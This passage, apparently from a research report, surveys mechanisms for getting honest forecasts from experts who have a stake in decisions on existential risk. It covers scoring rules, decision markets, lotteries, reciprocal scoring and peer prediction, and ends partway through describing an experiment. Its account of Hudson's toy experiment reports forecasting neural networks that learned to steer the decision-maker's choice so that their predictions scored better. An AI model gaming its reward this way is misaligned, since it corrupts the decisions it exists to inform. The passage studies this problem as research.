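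Precision is expensive because the largest profitable lie shrinks only with the square root of *k*. To divide that lie by ten, the foundation must multiply *k* by 100. Boutilier partly addresses this by making the penalty steep only near the threshold, because a lie that doesn't change the decision does no harm.

Estimating a stake to within $5,000 is hard when the stake is a consultancy fee, and much harder for the sewage team. A $5 million grant is worth less than $5 million to them, because most of it pays for work and they could earn salaries elsewhere. But they would also gain prestige and the satisfaction of seeing an idea they believe in adopted, whose value to them nobody can look up. Asking them is unlikely to help, because anyone who expects compensation for a stake has a reason to overstate it. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that no scheme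 can generally elicit honest reports of both the forecast and the stake if the decision-maker then chooses whatever looks best.

Consulting several experts also raises the cost. In an ordinary prediction market built on scoring rules, each forecaster in effect pays the one before, and the organiser pays only the last. Boutilier finds that this saving largely disappears when the forecasters have a stake in the answer, and that the organiser's subsidy seems bound to grow in proportion to the number of forecasters.

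His model also assumes that the decision doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes. In his example, a mayor consults a weather forecaster before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster may be related to the hall's owner, but the mayor's choice doesn't affect whether it rains. The drug stockpile fits this assumption, but most mitigation options don't, because they are meant to make a catastrophe less likely.

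### When the decision changes the outcome

If each option leads to a different probability, the foundation needs a forecast for every option but will see the result of only one. In the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using a decision market for this problem. A decision market is a set of markets, one for each option, and each market's price forecasts the outcome if that option is chosen. The prices guide the decision-maker's choice. After the choice, the organiser cancels the trades in the markets for the rejected options and pays out on the remaining one.

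Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how cancelling the markets for options that aren't chosen can reward a lie. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Earlier traders have put the chance at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, the organiser cancels the solar market, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. She then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company makes what she believes is the worse investment.

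A similar problem arises with a single expert whom the decision-maker scores once. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that uses a computer model to decide which patients need extra care. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If the model gives both figures accurately, the hospital provides the care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the model instead puts the risk with extra care above 90%, the hospital withholds it, the 90% forecast is accurate, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore favours the option with the more predictable result, which here means withholding care from patients who will probably die without it.

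Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, in general, no symmetric scoring rule avoids this when the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision-maker prefers. Hudson recounts the result, as do Chen and colleagues.

For rare disasters, the preference for predictable results is less harmful than the hospital example suggests. A measure that leaves a 1% chance of disaster has a more predictable result than one that leaves 2%, so an expert trying to maximise her Brier score would prefer the foundation to choose the safer one. But she would still prefer it if it cost a thousand times as much. Traders in a market also earn money by correcting earlier forecasts, so they gain most when the foundation chooses the option that everyone else misjudged most.

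### Choosing by lottery

Chen and colleagues show that honesty is strictly the best policy on every option only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, nothing the expert says about it can affect her pay. The organiser must also divide each score by the probability of the option chosen, a step that Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) write out in full in *Securities Based Decision Markets*. If the foundation chooses an option that had a 1% chance, the expert receives 100 times the ordinary score, and if it chooses one that had a 99% chance, she receives about 1.01 times. The probability and the multiplier cancel, so her expected pay is the same as if the foundation could observe the result of every option.

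In the energy example, suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 99% of the time. If the trader is honest, the company has a 1% chance of choosing solar, in which case her correction earns 100 times its usual score. Her average gain is therefore 2/9 of a point, which she could previously get only by lying. If she also claims that wind has no chance, she expects to lose 0.32 points on the wind forecast, for a net loss of about 0.10 points.

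Wang and Pfeiffer design an equivalent market in which people trade ordinary-looking contracts. A contract normally pays $1 if an event happens. In their market, a contract on the option with a 1% chance of being chosen pays $100 if the company chooses that option and the event happens. Traders pay in advance, so they can't lose more than they paid.

The lottery creates a real chance that the foundation will do the wrong thing. Suppose a measure would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and the foundation must pass it over 1% of the time to keep its experts honest. The lottery then adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, equivalent on average to 800,000 deaths in a population of 8 billion. The foundation could shrink the chance to 1 in 10,000, but the multiplier would rise to 10,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*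 (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) points out that small probabilities make rewards erratic and expose the decision-maker to very large losses in the worst case.

The foundation also has to keep its promise. Once the lottery has picked an option that everybody now thinks is worse, only the foundation's word stops it from taking the better one. Hudson doubts that people can usually commit to this. If the experts doubt it too, they have little reason to be careful about the unlikely options. (A lottery that the foundation really follows does have a side benefit. Chance sometimes makes the choice, so a forecast for an option depends less on the circumstances in which the foundation would have chosen it.)

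Even a perfectly credible lottery does not remove an expert's outside stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which option the decision-maker takes. If a four-point exaggeration raises an expert's chance of a $50,000 contract from 1% to 99%, it is worth $49,000 to her, and *k* must still be above $30.6 million to stop her. A trader with a stake may likewise accept losses to move a price, a possibility economists have tested in experimental markets. The foundation could combine the weighted score with Boutilier's compensation. That should deal with both problems, since the compensation would leave her indifferent between the decisions before she considered the score, but the foundation would still have to know her stake.

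### Doing without the lottery

Several researchers have looked for ways to get honest forecasts and still choose the best option every time. Chen and colleagues suggest asking one expert to recommend an option instead of forecasting the result of each. Wang and Pfeiffer note that the simplest way to make her want what the decision-maker wants is to give her a share of the result.

This works well against the $50,000 stake. If the foundation buys the stockpile, an expert with a 1.25% share of its costs and benefits pays $125,000, and she receives $1.25 million if an outbreak follows. If she believes the chance of an outbreak is 6%, she expects to lose $50,000 on the share, which exactly offsets her fee, so a slightly larger share would make her advise against buying. She risks far less than under the quadratic score because her loss grows with the size of the exaggeration rather than its square.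 If she believed the chance was 9%, she would still recommend buying, but the foundation's expected loss would be only $1 million. A share does require the foundation to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. Wang and Pfeiffer consider it an open question how to combine several such advisers when they disagree.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) replaces the lottery with experts' uncertainty about one another's reports. A lender asks members of a community which of their neighbours would repay a loan, and everyone reports at the same time. Since nobody knows what the others will say, each person thinks that any borrower might get the money. The lender can then simply lend to the most promising borrowers.

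Their paper also identifies a mistake a foundation could easily make, which is paying only for forecasts about the things it funds. Suppose the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment and pays a quadratic score on each loan but nothing on a refusal. Someone who believes the chance is 50% does better to report just over 60%, because that report has an expected score of about 0.48, while an honest one leads to a refusal and earns nothing. Paying a fixed 0.52 for each refusal removes the incentive to exaggerate.

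The recommenders in this model care only about their payments. Real neighbours also care about their relatives, and York and colleagues mention a field trial in which a different payment scheme only partly removed the incentive to lie for family members. The scheme also depends on recommenders being unable to guess what the others will report, and eight biosecurity experts who have argued with each other for years may be able to do so.

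### Forecasting something that will be known soon

In Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 paper, the decision-maker pays experts to predict what her own private evidence shows, so the payment doesn't depend on the outcome at all. This evidence is called a proxy because it stands in for the outcome. For example, the foundation might run a small blind trial of the sewage network and ask the experts to forecast the result before it publishes anything.

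An expert's forecast of the proxy can reveal what she knows. Suppose the network is equally likely to work or not, and any one trial gives the right answer two times in three. An expert whose own trial succeeded thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the network works, so she puts the chance that the foundation's trial succeeded at 5/9. If her own trial had failed, she would say 4/9. The foundation can therefore infer her trial's result from her forecast. It can then choose the best option without a lottery, because her pay depends on the foundation's trial and not on its decision.

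Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variations for a decision-maker who has no evidence. She can give one adviser a share of her profits in return for his evidence and pay the others to predict it. Or she can get evidence from two people by rewarding them for agreeing, with a correction for people who always give the same answer. They tested only the basic version, in a simulation where software agents learned by trial and error to forecast and choose between two options. They report that it performed about as well as a calculation with access to all the agents' information.

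All three versions assume that the experts' evidence is independent given the truth, and the two variations also fail if the people supplying the proxy collude with each other or with the forecasters. Experts who read the same papers may violate the independence assumption without doing anything wrong. The decision no longer affects an expert's score, but it still affects her contract. If her forecast would decide the matter, claiming 56% when she believes 44% costs her *k*/81, so *k* must exceed about $4 million to outweigh a $50,000 gain. This is less than $31.25 million only because she has to misstate her belief by more.

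Proxies are very useful for existential risk because people can score them within months. But they cover only the part of the estimate that a trial can test. Payments based on proxies don't reward anyone for correctly judging how much a good detection rate, for example, lowers the risk of extinction.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson responds to the impossibility result by proposing at least two forecasters, each paid their own score minus the average of the others' scores. The payments then sum to zero. If all the forecasters are honest, each earns nothing whichever option the decision-maker takes, so none of them gains by steering her towards an option whose outcome is easier to predict.

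The decision-maker looks only at the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. If one forecaster exaggerates the merits of a bad option and she chooses it, a rival who forecast it accurately would win money from the exaggerator. If all the forecasters understate the best option and she passes it over, one of them could have forecast it accurately, led her to choose it, and beaten the others on the result. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the option she would most prefer if she knew the truth. Among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of zero-sum payment can guarantee that. Forecasts for the options not taken may still be wrong, but not by so much that a forecaster could profit by correcting them.

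These proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson mainly has AI systems in mind, where two copies of a model can share the same information. Hudson tests the method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy learned to influence the choice. They became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum payment, accuracy rose across all the actions and the decision-maker's results continued to improve. The effect persisted when the two forecasts differed slightly, which gives some reassurance about the assumption of shared knowledge, though only from a toy experiment.

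Human experts on existential risk are far from knowing the true probabilities. They also care about more than their scores, although the method assumes they care about nothing else. If an enthusiast gains $50,000 from funding and has to exaggerate by four percentage points to get it, he loses 0.0016*k* to an honest rival, so the foundation still has to set *k* at $31.25 million to deter him, as at the start. The rival's honest forecast can't stop him from getting the funding, because the decision depends on the most favourable forecast. The foundation would also have to add a fixed fee to persuade anybody to take part, because the average payment is zero.

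### Prizes for the best forecaster

Most forecasting contests give a prize, a title or a job to whoever comes top, rather than paying everyone according to their score. This gives even people with no stake in the decision a reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of the prize rises to 80%.

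Some contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, held by the data-science company Kaggle. He said he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

A prize for the most accurate forecaster encourages entrants to report probabilities closer to zero than they believe when the events are rare disasters. Suppose a contest covers 20 independent events, each with a 2% chance of happening. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% for every event beats one who honestly said 2%. An organiser who then asked the winner about existential risk would be relying on someone who won by ignoring small probabilities.

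Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. They propose drawing the winner by lottery, with better scores giving better odds. With two forecasters, for example, each one's chance of winning can be set at 50% plus half the difference between her quadratic score and her rival's. In the example above, the first forecaster's chance of winning is then 50.5% if she reports her true 80% and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty improves her chance, but the winner is chosen almost at random. When there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. There are not enough such events for existential risk, so a contest has to use other questions, and its organisers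 have to hope that skill on those questions carries over.

### Payment after extinction

Because nobody can collect a score after extinction, a reporter who wants the most money should answer questions about extinction quite differently from other questions. Let *r* be the reported probability of extinction and *q* the reporter's true belief. Under the quadratic rule she receives *k*(1 − *r*²) if humanity survives and nothing of any use if it doesn't, so her expected payment is

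(1 − *q*) × *k*(1 − *r*²).

This is largest at *r* = 0 for every *q*, so a reporter should report zero whether they believe the chance of extinction is 50% or one in a million. The logarithmic rule has the same defect. A larger *k* only strengthens the incentive to report zero.

One way round this is for a person who doubts that the world will end to give money now to a person who fears that it will. The worrier repays a larger sum at an agreed date if humanity still exists. If the world ends first, the worrier benefits because she has had the use of the money and never repays it.

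A foundation could use such a bet to measure a reporter's belief by offering her $1,000 today and asking for the largest repayment she would accept. It then draws a repayment at random, and the bet goes ahead only if that repayment is no higher than her limit. Ignoring interest, a repayment of *R* costs her (1 − *q*)*R* on average, so she should accept anything up to 1,000/(1 − *q*) and has no reason to name any other limit. A belief of 10% corresponds to a limit of about $1,111, and a belief of 0.1% to about $1,001.

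The method works poorly for small risks. Over ten years at 5% interest, $100 grows to about $162.89. A 0.1% risk of extinction raises the fair repayment by 16 cents, whereas an interest rate of 5.1% instead of 5% raises it by $1.56. The reporter's answer would therefore depend more on her view of interest rates, or her need for cash, than on her estimate of extinction risk. If she believes the risk is 20%, the fair repayment is about $204, and the bet is much more informative.

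The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay years later. If he asks her to lock away enough money to guarantee repayment, she can't spend it before the catastrophe, so she gains nothing from the bet. Someone with large savings also has little use for the advance, since she could already spend more now.

An upfront bet doesn't remove a stake in the decision either. If the expert with $50,000 to gain overstated an extinction risk of 6% as 10%, she would lose at most about $44 for each $1,000 advanced. Even if the random draw always produced the repayment that hurt her most, the foundation would have to advance more than $1.1 million to outweigh her gain. The bet also reveals only her estimate of the overall risk. To learn how much a measure would help, the foundation would need one bet on the risk with the measure and another on the risk without it. Only one of these bets could take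 effect, so the foundation would again need a lottery between the options.

When the reporter's gain depends only on the decision, the foundation can pay Boutilier's compensation of $50,000 on the day it turns the programme down, without waiting for the outcome. If it has judged her stake correctly, this removes her financial reason to exaggerate the risk of extinction. It doesn't give her a financial reason to work out the right answer, which would require a score that pays after extinction.

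## Theory: scoring forecasters against each other

To pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, a scheme has to score their forecasts against something available now, such as other people's forecasts. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes that don't use the outcome. It describes a computer game in which two strangers label the same picture and score points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Paying for agreement therefore collects common knowledge, but a foundation consults experts to learn what other people don't know.

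Reciprocal scoring tries to improve on this by choosing carefully whose forecasts people have to match. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, assigns them at random to two separate teams, and asks both teams the same question. She then pays each member according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose forecasters are asked how many percentage points the sewage network would take off the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century. The organiser pays each forecaster $1,000 minus $100 times the squared difference between their answer and the other team's median. If that median is 2 points, a forecaster who said 3 receives $900 and one who said 5 receives $100. The organiser can pay them within days, without ever learning what the network would have achieved.

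To win the money, a forecaster has to guess what the other team will say. If she believes its members are skilled and want the right answer, her own best estimate is usually a good guide to theirs.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

People can also agree on a number that nobody believes. Karger and colleagues (2021) give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero with no work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each number is therefore an equilibrium, because if two forecasters give it, the third wins nothing by giving a different one. The organiser wants the answer that takes the most work, but she can't tell them to give it because she doesn't know what it is.

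Two assumptions rule out every equilibrium but the third. The first is that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who. The second, which the paper calls a common prior, is that everyone expects people who work hard to reach the same answer. Bob can then win only by matching Anna, which requires doing the modelling himself.

Anna has this power because everyone loses the prize if a single answer differs. She has much less power when the target is a median. If 49 members of a team of 50 copy the first figure they find online, that figure is the team's median whatever Anna says, and the other team's best strategy is to copy it too. The second assumption is also doubtful for existential risk, where experts and superforecasters studied the same question at length and still differed tenfold.

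### Why honesty pays in the model

A second model in the 2021 paper doesn't need an Anna, but it does need every forecaster to care at least a little about being right. Each forecaster's utility is

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here *f* is her forecast, θ is the true answer and *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts. The model uses the average for simplicity, although the organiser would use the median in practice. α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the prize for being close to the others, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort, *e*. Her effort gives her a private estimate, θᵢ, which is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*.

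Once she has her estimate, her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say:

*f* = [α/(α + π)] × E[θ | θᵢ] + [π/(α + π)] × E[*f̄* | θᵢ].

(The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which the 2022 report restores.) Her best guess about the truth is θᵢ. If the others report honestly, θᵢ is also her best guess about their average, because their estimates are right on average too. Both terms therefore equal θᵢ, so she reports θᵢ. A larger prize also makes her work harder, because a more precise estimate brings her closer to both the truth and the others' estimates.

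The prize alone can't do this. If α were zero and everybody else added 10 points to their estimates, she would add 10 points too, and nobody would have a reason to stop. With α at 1 and π at 9, she would add only 9. The others, expecting 9, would add 8.1, and so on down to zero. Even a slight concern for the truth rules out a shared exaggeration, as long as nobody gains from exaggerating.

The model also assumes that forecasters have no information except their own estimates, but real forecasters read the same reports. Suppose a well-known study puts the network's benefit at 1 point, while the forecasters' own research averages 3 and is just as reliable as the study. If each forecaster gave the two equal weight, as she should, the average forecast would be 2. Under the same utility function, each gives her own research a weight of only α/(2α + π), which is 1/11 when α is 1 and π is 9, so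 the average forecast is about 1.2. The paper doesn't consider this case, but the result follows from its formula. Forecasters favor the study because they know the others have read it, which makes it a safer guide to what the others will say than private research is. A bigger prize leads them to give their own research even less weight.

Karger and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which one forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others know. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But if the foundation divided its eight experts into two teams of four, that chance would be 66%. Whoever found the article would also have to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

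To discourage laziness, they would require visible contributions to team discussions and hold contests for the best written reasoning. Cheating is harder to prevent in a small field, because a forecaster with a friend on the other team could ask for that team's median forecast. They suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions and using more than two teams.

### Adding a stake in the decision

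Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased and shift their own forecasts to match. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect this of each other. Their model includes no outside reward for a high or low forecast, so it can't show what happens when the organiser has to rely on people with a stake in the answer.

The following calculation extends their model and is not a result from the paper. Suppose a forecaster gains β for every unit she adds to her forecast, so that her utility has an extra term, β*f*. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that everyone sees the same signal, equal to θ.

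If she is the only one with a stake among many forecasters, the others report θ. Her best forecast is then

*f* = θ + β/(2(α + π)).

The prize limits how much she exaggerates, because exaggerating moves her estimate away from the others'. With α = 1, π = 9 and β = 2, she exaggerates by 0.1. Raising π to 99 would cut that to 0.01.

If they all share the stake, they all exaggerate by the same amount. They still agree with each other, so the exaggeration costs them none of the prize, and only their own concern for the truth restrains them. Each one reports

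*f* = θ + β/(2α).

With the same numbers, the exaggeration is 1, ten times as large as before. The prize, π, no longer appears in the formula, so raising it would not improve the forecasts.

Using the median as the target protects against bias from a minority. If the target were the average and a quarter of the forecasters had the stake, the average would be too high by 0.25. A median target stays at θ as long as fewer than half the members of each team share the stake. Once more than half of both teams share it, both medians rise by the full 1. The remaining members have no stake, but they exaggerate by 0.9 to win the prize, because reciprocal scoring rewards them for copying the bias.

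Small teams can produce inflated medians even when most experts have no stake. Three of the foundation's eight experts would run the sewage network. If the foundation randomly divides the eight into two teams of four, there is a 1 in 7 chance that all three are on the same team. If everybody knew this had happened, that team's median would be too high by about 0.53. The other team's median would be too high by 0.47, although none of its members would gain from funding the network.

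The foundation can avoid this by spreading the three across more or larger teams. That won't work for a stake that nearly everyone shares. All eight work on pandemics and may benefit if people think pandemics are likely, so reciprocal scoring could give a fair estimate of how well the network works but an inflated estimate of the danger it addresses. The foundation would then have to find people with a smaller stake or a stronger concern for the truth, which is a good argument for using superforecasters. It could also pay Boutilier's compensation to cancel the stake. But if it underestimated everybody's β by 0.2, they would all still exaggerate by 0.1, however large the prize.

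### The tournament proposed in 2022

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose using reciprocal scoring to compare mitigation options. Two teams would estimate how much each policy would change the risk if the government implemented it immediately. Members would first work alone, then discuss their answers. Each team would explain its estimates and predict the other team's. If the two teams ranked the policies in the same order, the tournament would have achieved its goal. If not, the organisers might hold another round, in which each team predicted how the other had reacted to the first set of forecasts and explanations.

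The teams would also break each estimate down using a conditional tree, a diagram that divides a distant event by what happens on the way to it. For the sewage network, one branch might cover pandemics in which governments respond to a warning within a week, and another those in which they don't. Two teams that disagreed about the network's overall benefit might then find that they agreed about how often it detects pathogens and disagreed only about how governments would behave, so they could focus their argument on that.

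The organisers would also run the consistency check on the $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system. The check could reveal, for example, that some forecasters think it worse to cancel a useful programme than to fail to start one. It is much less likely to reveal that a forecaster has a stake in the answer, because an astronomer whose salary depends on the system has reason to exaggerate its benefits whether the organisers call it an existing programme or a new option.

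Karger and colleagues also estimate how much these methods might reduce the risk. They imagine a 10% chance that a biological catastrophe wipes out humanity by 2100. A policy-maker who asks a trusted expert to pick a measure lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, to 8%. They suppose that a mitigation tournament would find a policy 1.2 times as effective, for a reduction of 2.4 points. They also assume that three earlier exercises, which would supply better explanations, questions and forecasts, would multiply that reduction by 1.25, 1.1 and 1.3 respectively. The total reduction would be about 4.3 points, lowering the risk to about 5.7%.

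They call these figures guesswork. None of the multipliers comes from data. The tournament itself accounts for only 0.4 of the 2.3 points gained over asking the expert. The example also assigns "top biosecurity experts" to the two teams, although the case for reciprocal scoring depends on forecasters having proven records and no motive except accuracy.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They consider this a greater danger here than in their proposed contests over explanations, where organisers can eventually check against events whether an explanation improved anyone's forecasts. A shared stake in the answer would produce the same kind of agreement, and the organisers couldn't tell by comparing the teams whether they were biased, mistaken or right.

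### Other ways to score without an outcome

Other methods also score people against each other. Lehmann explains that this branch of theory assumes reporters care about their payment but not about what the decision-maker does with the answer. He writes that advisers who want to influence the decision need different mechanisms. The methods still differ in how much it costs to restrain one adviser with a stake.

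Under the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. They are paid for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say the sewage network would work, when the typical prediction was 25%. A "yes" then earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a "no" earns ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

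This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in the network expects to find more believers than a sceptic does, so she expects the group to underestimate their number. Lehmann notes that the method requires a large group, a fixed list of answers and people who started with the same beliefs. If an honest sceptic expected "no" to earn 0.69 points more than "yes", the foundation could outweigh a $50,000 stake by paying about $72,000 per point. This is far less than the $31.25 million it needed to stop a four-point exaggeration, because to lie she would have to give the opposite answer, not just change a number slightly. But Lehmann reports that the truth serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as the honest one, so a group that shares a stake can agree to answer "yes" and still collect the foundation's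 money.

Choice-matching pairs a question nobody can check with a forecast that can be scored. The foundation might ask experts whether the network would substantially lower the risk of extinction, and how likely it is to pass a trial next year. It would pay each expert partly for the accuracy of her own trial forecast and partly for the average accuracy of others who gave the same answer about extinction. Suppose sceptics give the network a 30% chance of passing and believers give it 70%. Under a quadratic score, a sceptic expects other sceptics to earn 0.79 and believers 0.63, so she would rather be grouped with the sceptics. If half her payment depends on her group, pretending to be a believer lowers her expected score by 0.08 points, so the foundation could offset a $50,000 stake by paying $625,000 per point. She loses less by pretending if other sceptics do the same, because the "yes"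 group then includes more people who share her forecast.

The organiser also has to find a checkable question whose answer is correlated with the answer to the uncheckable one. Lehmann describes a study in Warsaw that paired willingness to pay for solar panels with support for spending on reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people who favoured one would tend to favour the other, and 25% thought they would be less keen on it. For the sewage network, an expert could reasonably expect the trial to succeed but doubt that governments would act on the network's warnings.

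Surrogate scoring works directly with probabilities. The organiser uses everybody's forecasts to build a stand-in for the missing outcome, estimates how often the stand-in is wrong, and corrects the scores. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how such a correction can preserve the incentives of a proper scoring rule. Suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time whether or not the event happens, and a forecaster gives the event a 90% chance. Her Brier penalty would be 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. If the stand-in indicates that it happened, the organiser gives her a corrected penalty of 4/3 of the first figure minus 1/3 of the second, or −0.257. If the stand-in indicates that it didn't, the organiser swaps the two figures, and the corrected penalty is 1.077. When the event really happened, her average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077, which comes to 0.01,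 the same as her Brier penalty for the true outcome.

To do this, the organiser needs the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the method to forecasts about scientific claims, explains that the organiser estimates them from all the participants' predictions over many questions. There are few comparable questions about existential risk. If all the participants exaggerate, the stand-in will be too high, and error estimates based on the same forecasts may not reveal this.

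Proxy scoring, a closely related method, compares each forecast directly with an estimate of the true probability. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that uses the average forecast as this estimate after moving it further from 50%, an adjustment with some empirical support. This adjustment would be dangerous for rare disasters, because squaring the odds, one way of making it, turns a 1% chance into about 0.01%.

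### Markets that settle themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use a later, better-informed forecast in place of the outcome. People report one after another, each seeing the earlier reports, and the market has some chance of closing after each report. The organiser scores everyone except the last few people against the final forecast.

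If the final forecast is *q*, someone who reported *p* earns *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). This is a logarithmic score with *q* in place of an outcome, and on average it pays most when *p* equals her expected value of *q*. The final forecaster will have seen her report and several later ones. If she expected that extra information to raise the forecast, she should have raised her own already, so her best prediction of *q* is what she believes now. Because the ending is random, the last person doesn't know that everyone else's pay depends on her.

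This result assumes that traders start with the same beliefs about how all the evidence fits together, don't care about the outcome, and can't affect it with their predictions (Brown and McCormick, *Carroll Mechanisms*, 2026). The last two conditions fail when the sewage team trades in a market that decides the team's funding. Traders who share the team's stake can push the price up, confident that the last trader will probably do the same.

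Brown and McCormick worry more about the first condition. They imagine two groups of traders with different basic assumptions. If the final forecaster came from the first group and ignored the second, the second group's pay would depend on assumptions its members reject. Those members would then have a reason to report the first group's beliefs rather than their own. Brown and McCormick conclude that the market probably doesn't reward honest reports in general when traders start from different beliefs. Experts and superforecasters who disagree about extinction may be two such groups.

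The organiser could put people she trusts last, an idea that Brown and McCormick credit to the original paper. Traders with a stake in the answer would then have to predict what a neutral forecaster would say. This would help when the traders share the same stake, provided the neutral forecaster knew enough not to accept their earlier exaggerations.

She could also ask traders for their evidence. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market where people can submit evidence, predictions or both. It warns that the usual guarantees don't fully apply when the same people trade and check each other's evidence. That would often happen in a field with only a few dozen specialists.

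### Recent extensions, and the case for occasional checks

Most of these methods are forms of peer prediction, which rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the original version. If a reporter's private information reveals nothing about the report she is scored against, she does at least as well by always giving the same answer. Even when honesty is an equilibrium, uninformative answers may score just as well.

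Researchers now apply the approach to AI systems too. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates and trains language models by rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict the other participants' answers. Its proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that the other participants are also honest.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) comes closer to the problem of stakes, because it adds a peer score to a reporter's other incentives. Everyone reports at the same time, and the organiser can increase the score until it discourages lying. This works only if every possible lie implies a different prediction about the others' reports than the truth does, and if the extra information that scoring reveals doesn't change what people stand to gain later. The first condition fails if, for example, a biosecurity expert exaggerates her own programme's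 merits but would expect the same reports from her colleagues either way.

A foundation that only needs to know which measure is best could ask for rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proposes paying each person according to how many pairs of options she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer, and proves that honest ranking gives the best distribution of payments under several standard models of how people form rankings. If there are five measures, an expert who moves her own programme from fourth place to first reverses three of the ten pairs. Even if her peer's ranking were certain to match her honest one, the foundation would have to pay about $16,700 per matching pair to outweigh a $50,000 stake. If her peer also wanted that programme to win and ranked it first, moving it to first place would increase her pay.

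When a foundation can check some answers, it may do better not to compare experts with each other. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) studies an organiser who can compare a random sample of reports with the truth. The paper proves that, for a broad class of schemes, adding peer prediction increases the number of checks she needs. Peer prediction gives people a reason to stick with whatever the group is doing, even if that means agreeing on uninformative answers, so there must be enough checks to outweigh that incentive. If pay depends only on the checks, each person can ignore what the others say.

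The foundation could therefore ask its experts to forecast the results of 20 possible trials of the sewage network, run two trials chosen at random, and score only the forecasts for those two. It would still have to outweigh or cancel each expert's stake, but the experts couldn't protect their scores by agreeing on an exaggerated detection rate. The foundation can't test forecasts about extinction this way, so for that part of the estimate it can rely only on agreement among the experts.

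## Experiments with reciprocal scoring

In a 2021 preprint, Karger and colleagues report two tests of reciprocal scoring. One was an online experiment with questions whose answers would be known within a month, so the organisers could check everyone's accuracy. The other was a tournament on the effects of COVID-19 policies, where estimates could not be checked against later events.

### An experiment with checkable questions

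In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 195 for rushing, failing attention checks or giving logically impossible forecasts, which left 1,284. Each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park, the number of earthquakes worldwide and new COVID-19 cases in India. For each, they gave a best estimate, which they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below, and four other figures to show their uncertainty. The lowest was a figure they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below, and the highest was one they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding.

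The organisers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so its members gained nothing by being accurate. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

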